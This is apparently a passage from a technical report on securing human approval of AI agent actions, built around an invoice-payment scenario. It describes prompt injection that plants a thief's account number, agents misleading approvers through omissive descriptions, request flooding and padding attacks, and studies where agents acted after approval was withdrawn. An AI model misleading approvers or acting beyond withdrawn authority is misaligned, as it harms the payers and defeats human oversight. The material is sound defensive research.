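Reading and changing the approval's status in one indivisible step prevents a double payment when two copies of the agent send the same identifier at the same moment. If the gateway read the status and then changed it in a separate operation, it could read "approved" for both requests, and both payments would go out.

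If $\Delta$ is the descriptor and $H$ the digest function, the digest $h$ and the value $c$ that the passkey signs are

$$h = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta)), \qquad c = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\text{tag},\ h,\ \text{id},\ n,\ g))$$

JCS is a standard way to write structured data so that the same data always produces the same bytes. The tag is a fixed label for ASU approvals, id is the approval identifier and $n$ is the nonce. The last field, $g$, is the digest of a standing grant, or empty if the manager approves only this payment. Writing the fields as structured data prevents an attack in which one signature counts for two different approvals. If the gateway joined the fields end to end, identifier 12 followed by nonce 3 would give the same text as identifier 1 followed by nonce 23.

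Other designs follow the same pattern. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that puts the action in a standard form, checks the evidence for its protected fields and uses up a permission in a ledger before executing. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) takes an older requirement for digital signatures, that people see exactly what they sign, and applies it to agents. Each approval in Weng's prototype carries the digest of one action, and the prototype refused all three actions that he swapped in after approval. Weng calls this a demonstration that the code is correct, not an empirical finding. The prototype doesn't itself intercept the agent's actions, so it has to assume that the agent can't act without going through it. ASU and all other gates depend on the same condition.

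### The digest check on the invoice

A simplified descriptor for the payment might contain:

```
tool:       bank_transfer
account:    the supplier's account
amount:     4800 EUR
invoice:    2291
requester:  clerk
session:    71
```

The manager signs its digest, $h$. The gateway would then treat the agent's next request as follows:

| Request after approval | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same call with its arguments in another order | $h$ | The gateway pays |
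| The thief's account | Different | Refused |
| 4,900 euros | Different | Refused |
| Another invoice for 4,800 euros from the same supplier | Different | Refused, although the amount and payee match |
| The same call, after the gateway has paid | $h$ | Refused: the approval is used up |

The comparison depends on how the gateway rewrites calls. Different spellings of the same action should produce the same digest, while different actions must produce different ones. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the strongest outside design they tested, can fail the first requirement. It writes decimal numbers in Python's style, so a verifier written in another language would have computed a different digest for three of five sample numbers. That mistake blocks a legitimate action but lets nothing false through. Giving two different actions the same digest would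 be worse, because an approval for one would also unlock the other.

The effect of a tool call can change after approval even if the call itself doesn't. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. The approved call might contain a recipient's nickname, a database query or a default value whose meaning could change before the call runs. The problem arises if the company protects against false data by removing the account number from the transfer tool's arguments and having ordinary code fill it in from the supplier register. The descriptor then reads "pay supplier 17". If someone edits the register after the manager signs, the digest still matches, but the money goes to a new account. The gateway should look up the account first and include it in what she signs.

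*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) goes further and has the user approve a result. Its system, EffectMatch, lists the objects an action may change, the changes it may make and the data that must stay the same. If part of an order has shipped and the user asks to cancel the rest, the list contains the items to cancel, the refund amount and the refund method, and it marks the shipped items as unchanged. The system then checks what the agent did against that list. Someone has to write the rules that produce such a list, and the researchers wrote theirs by hand for each kind of task.

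Neither a digest nor a list of effects can show that the supplier's account number was correct when the manager signed.

### Seven properties and three assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues break down a trustworthy approval into seven properties:

- The agent can't read, forge, answer or reuse the approval, or draw over the screen that asks for it.
- The approver's signature covers exactly the action that runs.
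- Each approval expires and leads to at most one execution.
- Trusted code produces everything on the approval screen except a marked box for the agent's own explanation, and two different actions never look identical.
- Anyone with the approver's public key can verify that her key signed this action.
- A standing grant covers only actions that match every approved argument, apart from the arguments it leaves open within a stated limit.
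- The agent can't obtain approval by sending a large number of requests.

They then checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about a security protocol or finds an attack that breaks it. The attacker in the model chooses every tool call, sees everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin tested 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and each came out as the researchers expected. The main proofs rest on three assumptions:

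- The manager decides from the trusted part of the screen and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the manager can enrol her first key.
- The approval page shows the same payment that it asks her key to sign.

The last assumption is necessary because a passkey signs a value without displaying what it means, so a dishonest page could show the supplier's payment and obtain a signature for the thief's. When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found the corresponding attack. Without the first, for instance, the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice and the manager approves it, but the real call pays 500 to the attacker.

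The proof that an approval works only once needs none of the three assumptions. The proof that the manager's key signed this digest needs only the one about enrolment, so her signature remains good evidence of what her key signed even if a false explanation misled her. The model leaves out expiry, on the grounds that a fresh identifier already prevents reuse, so it doesn't prove that the gateway rejects an unused approval after its deadline. The proofs cover the protocol, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, which could contain bugs.

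### How binding performed in tests

Kodathala and colleagues compared several forms of approval by running the same scripted attacks against each, with the agent fully under the attacker's control. They replaced the human approver with a simulation that reads the main fields on the screen and misses each kind of difference with a set probability.

Four attacks took place after the approval. The agent changed the arguments, reused an approval, extended a standing grant to a new recipient, or redirected a file link so that the approved name pointed to another file. All four succeeded in every attempt when the approval named only the run or session, and none succeeded against ASU. A one-time code, which is not tied to a specific action, also failed every time against changed arguments and the redirected link.

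The researchers say these results were to be expected because an approval that doesn't name an action can always be used for a different one. The zeros for changed arguments, reuse and the redirected link follow from the design and should hold whoever the approver is, but the zero for stretched grants depends on the approver. With a simulated approver who approves 30% of requests without reading them, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against ASU, compared with 30% against a similar design that offered no standing grants. According to the researchers, a careless approval of a grant also approves the grant's later uses.

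Tying an approval to one action doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. In a replay of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, every design that did this completed all 97. ASU took about 3.5 milliseconds to handle a call that needed approval and about the same time to check a signature, not counting network delays or the time a person takes to decide.

### What ten agent runtimes do by default

Most developers use the approval pause that comes with their agent software, so Kodathala and colleagues examined what that pause guarantees in ten runtimes. They ran test programs on nine, with a stand-in for the model, and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine has no approval mechanism, and two have both a general way to ask for human input and a specific approval step, which the researchers assessed separately. Their results therefore have twelve rows, and in eight of them the researchers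 could measure whether the approved arguments were the ones that ran.

A runtime passed if neither a program that could resume the paused run nor someone with write access to the run's saved state could change the arguments. It got a partial mark if it stopped only the program. Letting the approver edit the arguments didn't count as a failure.

| Approval mechanism | Result | What happens to the approved arguments |
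|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ |
| AutoGen, approval for running code | Pass | It runs exactly the code the person approved |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The arguments stay on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejected all five mismatched confirmations, but someone who can write to the session store can change the arguments |
| LangGraph | Fail | It runs whatever arguments the saved state holds on resuming |
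| Agno | Fail | It runs whatever arguments the saved state holds on resuming |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Fail (low severity) | A later piece of code can change arguments that an earlier one approved |

Such substitution has also occurred in released products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts 17 security advisories for now-fixed flaws in which an approval either didn't cover the action that ran or still applied after the facts behind it had changed.

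Reuse was a more common weakness than substitution. Five runtimes, including the OpenAI kit that passed the first test, correctly allowed an approval to be used only once during a normal run. But when the researchers restored an earlier copy of the run's saved state and resumed it, the action ran a second time, because the rollback had erased the record that the approval had been used. A nonce kept in a separate store would have survived the rollback. The approval steps in AutoGen and CrewAI avoided the problem by asking again for every call.

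The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags in the state of the run, so none gives a third party a record it can verify. The researchers found no limit on pending requests in any of the seven rows where they could measure it, and in five runtimes a single model turn raised 20 requests. These are default behaviours, and a company can fix several of them without changing runtimes by storing each approval with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a paused run.

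### One decision, several tokens

Many systems give the agent a token after approval, and the tool accepts each token only once. Suppose the finance manager approves the 4,800-euro payment. The agent receives a token and the bank pays, but the bank's confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent has no record that the payment went through, so it requests approval again. The software finds a valid approval and issues a second token. The bank accepts that one too, so the supplier receives 9,600 euros even though each token was used only once.

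Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. To measure how often agents would cause it, they gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, such as a timeout or a lost confirmation. Even without an attacker, the models made 4,036 requests to repeat the same action in 10,152 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after the agent had restarted or delegated the work. A system that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a new one for every repeated request.

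Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the decision itself. The record combines the action, the approver's confirmation and a budget $b$, the number of times the action may run, which is normally one. A second request for the same action under the same confirmation returns the existing record and creates no new budget. If $N_{\text{issue}}$ counts the uses that the system makes available, $N_{\text{admit}}$ the uses that it lets through to the tool and $N_{\text{effect}}$ the payments that actually happen, CapLease aims to guarantee

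$$N_{\text{effect}} \le N_{\text{admit}} \le N_{\text{issue}} \le b$$

Before calling the bank, CapLease marks the use as "prepared" and gives it a fixed key, which it sends with the payment. If the system crashes or the confirmation is lost, CapLease retries with the same key. A bank that supports such keys recognises the repeat and returns the first result without paying again. If the bank ignores the key, CapLease can still limit how many uses it admits, but the first inequality may fail.

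Xu and colleagues also ran 282 matched workflows against several systems. Systems that checked only whether an action was authorised let every repeated request through. A design with single-use grants tied to the exact action stopped a second use of the same grant, but issued a new grant for each repeated request. CapLease issued no new grants, and neither did an ordinary server database with the same records and rules, which shows that the protection comes from storing the decision and not from any particular form of token. The researchers also killed and restarted the software at different points in 12,000 tests, and no duplicate action occurred as long as the receiving service honoured the key.

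Those guarantees assume that the software recognises when two differently written calls are the same action. With rules tailored to each tool, it missed about three of 324 equivalent pairs (0.9%), compared with 13.9% without those rules. It never treated two actions with different effects as the same.

ASU avoids automatic reissue because it ties the signature to one approval identifier. If the agent asks again after the payment, the manager gets a new approval screen, but she may well approve the second request if the agent reports that the first attempt failed. The gate also checks that the invoice is still unpaid, but this helps only after the bank's confirmation has reached the company's records, and in this case it had not. A fixed payment key for each invoice would therefore be useful with any of these designs.

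### Checking authority at the moment of payment

An expiry time limits how late someone can use an approval. In UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, an example approval expires after 15 minutes and has a nonce that works once. The relevant facts can change within those 15 minutes, so in the slides the program also rechecks them just before it acts. If anything has changed, the program stops and prepares a new approval request, since it should "never silently stretch the old approval".

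A recheck still leaves a short gap. The gate confirms that the manager's approval is in force, the manager withdraws it, and then the bank pays. Santos-Grueiro proposes to close the gap with commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes the change checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step. For the invoice, five things would have to be true at that moment:

- The approval is still in force and names this whole payment.
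- The facts it relied on still hold, such as the supplier's entry in the register.
- Any step that had to come first is complete.
- The payment about to run is the one the manager approved.
- The task that requested it still has permission to continue.

All five have to belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approves the payment when the supplier's entry is at version 7. The entry changes to version 8, she approves the payment again, and then she withdraws the second approval. A careless check might pass because the first approval is still in force and the second matches version 8, even though neither approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro found this mistake only in cases he constructed, but it could easily occur in a gate that collects its evidence from several databases.

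He tested three small systems, each with four authorised and four unauthorised cases. Rechecking the object just before the change still let through nine of the 12 unauthorised changes. Combining the check and the change into one indivisible step stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorised changes. These results show that the mechanism works as specified, but not how often such cases occur.

The check is harder to build when the approval system and the bank are separate, because neither can freeze the other's records. Santos-Grueiro's answer is a reservation. The approval system issues a single-use permission for the exact payment with a short lifetime, and the paying service uses it up as it pays. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation that the system has already issued. If the lifetime is $\tau$ and each computer's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the true time, the payment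 can happen at most

$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the system issued the reservation. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a withdrawn approval could survive for 1.002 seconds. Shorter lifetimes reduce that risk but cause more failures. With 16 requests at once on a cloud machine, every one completed with a one-second lifetime, but only 95.5% did with a tenth of a second. For an accounts department, one second seems a small price.

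Relying on the agent to notice a withdrawal works badly. Santos-Grueiro ran agents through simulated office work and altered the approval or a related fact partway through. The agents' instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. When they received no notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a clear notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. Notices are therefore well worth sending, but an approval can always be withdrawn after the agent last checks it. When the service enforced the rule itself, there were no unauthorised changes, but the test design guaranteed this result because it used the same rule to label changes as unauthorised.

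### Limits on standing grants

Asking the finance manager about every small payment would waste her time and probably make her read each request less carefully. A standing grant lets the agent repeat an approved kind of action within limits. The main danger is that those limits are wider than she intended.

The European regulation offers some well-tried limits. A payment company may skip full authentication for payments to a payee on the customer's trusted list, but needs it whenever the customer creates or changes that list. In a series of payments with the same amount and payee, only the first needs full authentication. The company may also skip it for remote payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the customer has spent no more than 100 euros, or made no more than five such payments, since last authenticating.

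The accounts agent's limit of 1,000 euros applies to each payment separately, with no running total. A dishonest clerk could split the 4,800-euro invoice into five payments of 960 euros, and none would need approval. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting a payment always worked without a running total and never with one. ASU's standard settings require a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, and a standing grant can't replace that approval. An attacker could avoid the ten-minute window by spreading the payments over several days, so a company would also want a weekly or monthly total for each supplier.

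ASU's own grants are narrow. When the manager approves a payment, she can tick a box to allow similar ones. The gateway then builds the grant from the call she approved, and her signature covers the grant's digest, so the agent can't change it. Every argument stays fixed unless the grant frees it. The gateway can free an amount up to a maximum or text up to a set length, but never a recipient, account, file path or web address. Each grant also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry date, and works only for one tool in one session. A grant for this supplier could cover next week's invoice only if the same session were still open and the grant freed the invoice number as text.

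Standing grants fit commit-time authorization if the system treats each use as a separate decision. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval system use the grant's recorded scope to derive a new permission for each exact payment. The company can then withdraw the grant at any time, and the next payment will fail.

Grants that are harmless individually can together allow something the company has forbidden. For example, if one grant lets the agent export the supplier list and another lets it email an outside consultant, the agent can send the list to the consultant. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time can't detect this. It proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows the reviewer what workflow the pending action would complete. The accompanying monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe actions that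 ran when it was used as a gate. A simpler precaution is to avoid giving the same agent grants that would be dangerous in combination, but this requires someone to identify those combinations in advance.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in 2025, puts many of these ideas into a format for purchases by agents. The agent acts under a mandate that states what the user has allowed. For a specific purchase, the user sees the shopping cart on a trusted screen and signs it, typically with a key held in secure hardware. For purchases made while the user is away, an open mandate sets limits such as the payee, the currency or a budget.

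Kodathala and colleagues tested the protocol's reference code, and its checks rejected every attempt they made to misuse a signed mandate. The code stores the amount as a single whole number, so the agent can't add a second, negative amount that makes the total look small. It identifies the payee by the merchant's ID, not the displayed name, so a misleading name can't redirect the money. If an open mandate fixes the payee or the currency, the agent can't substitute another.

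Budget checks are less reliable. The code adds up spending only if the company integrating it records earlier payments and supplies the total. Otherwise, it compares each payment with the full budget, so two payments of 4,800 euros would both pass under a mandate with a budget of 5,000 euros. The gap is in the integration rather than the signature, and the company can close it with the same kind of lasting record that CapLease keeps, stored where the agent can't edit it.

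## What the approver sees, and what approval cannot fix

The finance manager's approval can cover exactly the payment that runs and still be a mistake if she misunderstood what she was signing. Suppose the thief's email has led the agent to put his account number in the call. The agent asks her, "May I pay invoice 2291 for 4,800 euros to the supplier's registered account?" She knows the invoice is due, so she agrees. Her identity, her authority and the digest all pass the checks, and the gateway pays the thief. The agent's claim that the account was the supplier's registered one came from a fake register lookup in the email.

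### Three ways to ask

Kodathala and colleagues compare three ways to put the question to an approver. On the invoice, they would look like this:

| Display | Who writes the text | Where she answers | What she reads about the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the agent's chat | The agent | In a chat the agent can write to | "The supplier's registered account" |
| Card worded by the agent | The agent | On her phone | "The supplier's registered account" |
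| Trusted card | Code the agent can't influence, using the call that will run | On her phone | The account number in the call, marked as new |

Asking for approval on the approver's phone stops the agent from answering for her, but she still decides from the agent's description, which can mislead by leaving something out. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent blind-copies an attacker. Its description of the email omits the attacker but is otherwise accurate. The trusted card shows both recipients in its title.

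Some software shows the approver too little even when nobody has altered the text. The Python SDK for the Model Context Protocol passes a tool server's question to the user unchanged. In a test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both ran after the user accepted. The protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode. The sample card for Google's payments protocol shows a name the merchant chose, but the signature covers the merchant's ID, so two merchants with different IDs can look the same.

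Web pages can interfere with approvals too. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who fill an approval request with harmless text to push the dangerous part out of view. The paper's card takes the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own interface, which the page can't change, and shows whether the request came from the user or the page. Across 24 scenarios, the card reduced the attack success rate from 68–100%, depending on the model, to zero, and the agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks. A program stood in for the person confirming, so the result is little evidence of how carefully people would read the card.

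### What belongs on a trusted card

ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, follows six rules when it writes a card:

- Mark the type of each value and put text in quotation marks, so that two different actions never produce the same card.
- Make invisible characters visible, and shorten long values with a warning and a button that shows the rest.
- Keep argument names the agent chose apart from the card's own labels. Otherwise, the agent could call an argument "Verified by".
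- Name every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and check whether each recipient is new.
- Flag any command that contains further program code.
- Put the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted.

*Tool Approval*, part of the documentation for a toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds a useful precaution. If the code that prepares a tool's display fails, the toolkit rejects the call instead of falling back on a plainer display.

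A card for the misdirected invoice payment might read:

```
PAY 4800 EUR to "XX12 3456 7890 4417"
WARNING:    first payment to this account

Tool:       bank_transfer
Amount:     4800 EUR
Account:    "XX12 3456 7890 4417"
Invoice:    "2291"
Requester:  clerk
Session:    71

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED)   [closed]
```

The manager probably doesn't know the supplier's account number, so the number alone may not alert her, but the warning should. If the company has paid this supplier for years, a first payment to this account means either that the supplier has changed banks or that somebody is trying to steal the money. The card is accurate in both cases, so she has to phone the supplier to find out which it is. The gateway could make the change more obvious by also showing the account used for the last payment.

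### Simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested the displays on programs that simulated human approvers with assumed habits. The results show how much a display could help under those assumptions, but not how often people would catch an attack.

In the main test, the agent claimed to be carrying out the user's request while asking to carry out an attacker's. Across 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent worded the card. With ASU's trusted card, it succeeded 3% of the time against a program that stood in for the approver and compared the whole card with the correct action. Those successes were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. A real approver would do worse than the program, because they would not have the correct action to compare against.

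Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the screen showed one. With this approver, the trusted card did not lower the attack success rate, which stayed at 54%. Removing the explanation reduced it to 5%. A company that keeps the explanation, perhaps because it helps approvers understand honest requests, is relying on them to give more weight to the rest of the card.

Leaving out other details can also let more attacks succeed. One test used a card that showed only the payee and amount, with an approver who read the main fields and sometimes missed a difference. With honest descriptions, attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the full card. A short card may suit a bank transfer, but for an email it leaves out the text and any additional recipients.

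### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a language model approve actions, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on the same 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks.

| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted card | 98% | 16% |

Every model did better with the card than with the agent's description alone. With only the description, no model caught an extra recipient, a forged account of the action or text hidden by padding, because the description contained no sign of them. The models did catch 96% of look-alike web addresses, because the description repeated the address. With the card, they did worst on attacks that substituted a plausible value, but still refused 88% of them.

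Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. The emails and uploads contained placeholder text instead of real content, and the card showed this text while the description didn't. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the approver gave the placeholder as the reason. Without those, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2%. The flaw explains little of the improvement on attacks. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, approvers who saw the card would still have refused 92% of attacks.

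Removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference to these models, which suggests they judged the call by the card's other fields. A study with people would have to test whether the finance manager would do the same.

### A second device and repeated requests

The researchers tested what the manager's phone contributed to ASU's protection by showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer. The results were identical in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing grants.

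This negative result applies only when the attacker controls the agent but not the computer's display. Under that condition, the card was equally trustworthy in both places. If malicious software can change what the computer shows, a separate phone should help. The phone's key also provides a signature that an auditor can check. The tests suggest that a company whose display is safe should fix the card before it buys a second device.

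Better cards didn't solve flooding, in which the agent keeps sending requests until the approver agrees to one. Without limits, flooding succeeded every time against the approver who sometimes missed differences. ASU allows one open request per session, caps calls per minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, flooding still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time.

Limiting the number of approval requests reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the approver can make a mistake on any request still allowed. If an approver misses the attack one time in five, independently each time, an agent allowed three requests will get the attack approved at least once about 49% of the time. The real figure could be lower if the approver becomes suspicious after the first refusal, or higher if they grow tired and agree.

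### What people do with accurate prompts

Three studies from 2026 put people in the approver's place or had them work with a compromised agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice data and asks to send that. The tool and recipient are both permitted, so a trusted card for this one call would look fine. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

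| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The volunteers made fewer mistakes when they saw more information, but even with the best display they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. After adjustment, the last display had an advantage of 7.9 percentage points over the full log, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The last display gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert, so an approver who sees one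 attack a year may well do worse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. The prompts described every action accurately.

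| Permission design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model decides some and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who could set rules mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask me", which they did for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Their approval rate isn't strictly comparable with the other groups' rates, because they never saw the actions that their rules had already allowed or blocked. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment.

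People may welcome an action they didn't request. In every group, more than 80% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the approval rates fall to about 32%, 40% and 61%, which is still high for actions such as reading private messages. Showing people fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably stricter.

People also seem to be poor at noticing when an agent is relying on false data. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with compromised agents, including one that recommended a job candidate because of a note hidden in a CV. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. Ordinary security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check. On the invoice card, the warning about a new account could hold the payment until the manager has looked at the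 previous account number.

### Approval fatigue

Most permission prompts are harmless, and people get used to saying yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness when most commands are safe. Users also rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they do object to some kinds of request.

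Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

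Code review shows a similar decline over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period in the same projects, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the rise.

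Developers who review generated code carefully may not review an agent's actions as carefully. In a developer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers in safety-critical work reported such approvals more often than others for six of seven action types.

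*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### A classifier that approves instead

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a language model acts as a classifier and decides most requests that would otherwise go to the user. In August 2026 the company made it the default in Claude Code for several paid plans. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project run without a check. Other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, go to the classifier. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders those. After three blocks in a row,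 or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results, so planted commands can't reach the classifier. The engineering account gives these error rates for an early version:

| Test set | Size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
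| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but accepted something in the conversation as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". The accounts agent makes the same kind of mistake when it reads "looks fine" as approval of a payment.

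In the 2026 experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers faced. It stopped 800 that a person had approved and let through only six that a person had refused. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, then attacked the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic has an interest in these results, and the experiment set a low standard by comparing its product with people clicking through someone else's work. A careful expert might do far better. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

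The classifier would be little help with the invoice. It would receive the clerk's request to pay the supplier and a transfer containing an account number, but neither the thief's email nor the supplier register. Anthropic accepts this limitation of hiding tool results. If the user never named an item, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a real result or invented it.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

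A company can ask a person to approve each call, a batch of related calls, a whole plan, or only actions above some level of risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds all four approaches in existing designs. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people may think harder about a plan than about one more command. But a plan to pay an invoice may not yet contain the account number, so approving the plan can't replace approving the payment.

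*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats the approver's attention as a limited budget that each prompt uses up. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with an approver who became more likely to agree after every prompt. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees gave 31%, of which 25 points came from actions the gateway no longer asked about. The figures show that removing a prompt helps only if the action is safe without one, but they don't identify a best policy, because the ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

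The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about an action's scope and risk, whether they could undo it, and whether it matched what they had asked for. In the accounts department, those criteria would lead to rules like these:

- Run lookups, and small payments to established accounts, without asking, as long as a running total stays within its limit.
- Ask about large payments, new accounts and changes to a supplier's bank details.
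- Refuse actions that nobody should approve through the agent, such as changes to the list of approvers.

Approval rules can depend on a tool call's arguments as well as on the tool. The British institute's toolkit, for example, can send mouse clicks and key presses to a person for approval while letting the same tool's other actions through. The agent's claim that a user asked for an action should never let that action skip approval. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, such a claim was enough to get an unauthorised entry into the agent's memory every time.

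Software can sometimes observe a computer command's effects before deciding whether to allow it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each proposed command once in a copy of the workspace and records what it does. In one test, each dangerous task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so no method could tell them apart from the text alone. Caper safely completed more of the dangerous tasks than any other method and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless ones. A company can't test a bank transfer this way unless the bank offers a realistic test system.

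### Harm that approval doesn't prevent

An approval step can block only the actions that reach it. If the policy lets the agent pay 800 euros without asking, even a perfect approval card won't stop an 800-euro theft. A cap on the running total limits theft by split payments, but the thief can still take whatever the cap allows. Lowering the limits would catch more thefts, but the approver would also see more prompts and tire of them sooner.

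Approval can also fail when the card is accurate and the approver reads it. Suppose the thief got his account number into the supplier register last month and has already received one payment. The card no longer marks the account as new, and a line showing the account last paid would also show his. The manager compares everything on the screen, finds no discrepancy and approves. The company may discover the fraud only when the supplier complains that last month's invoice is still unpaid.
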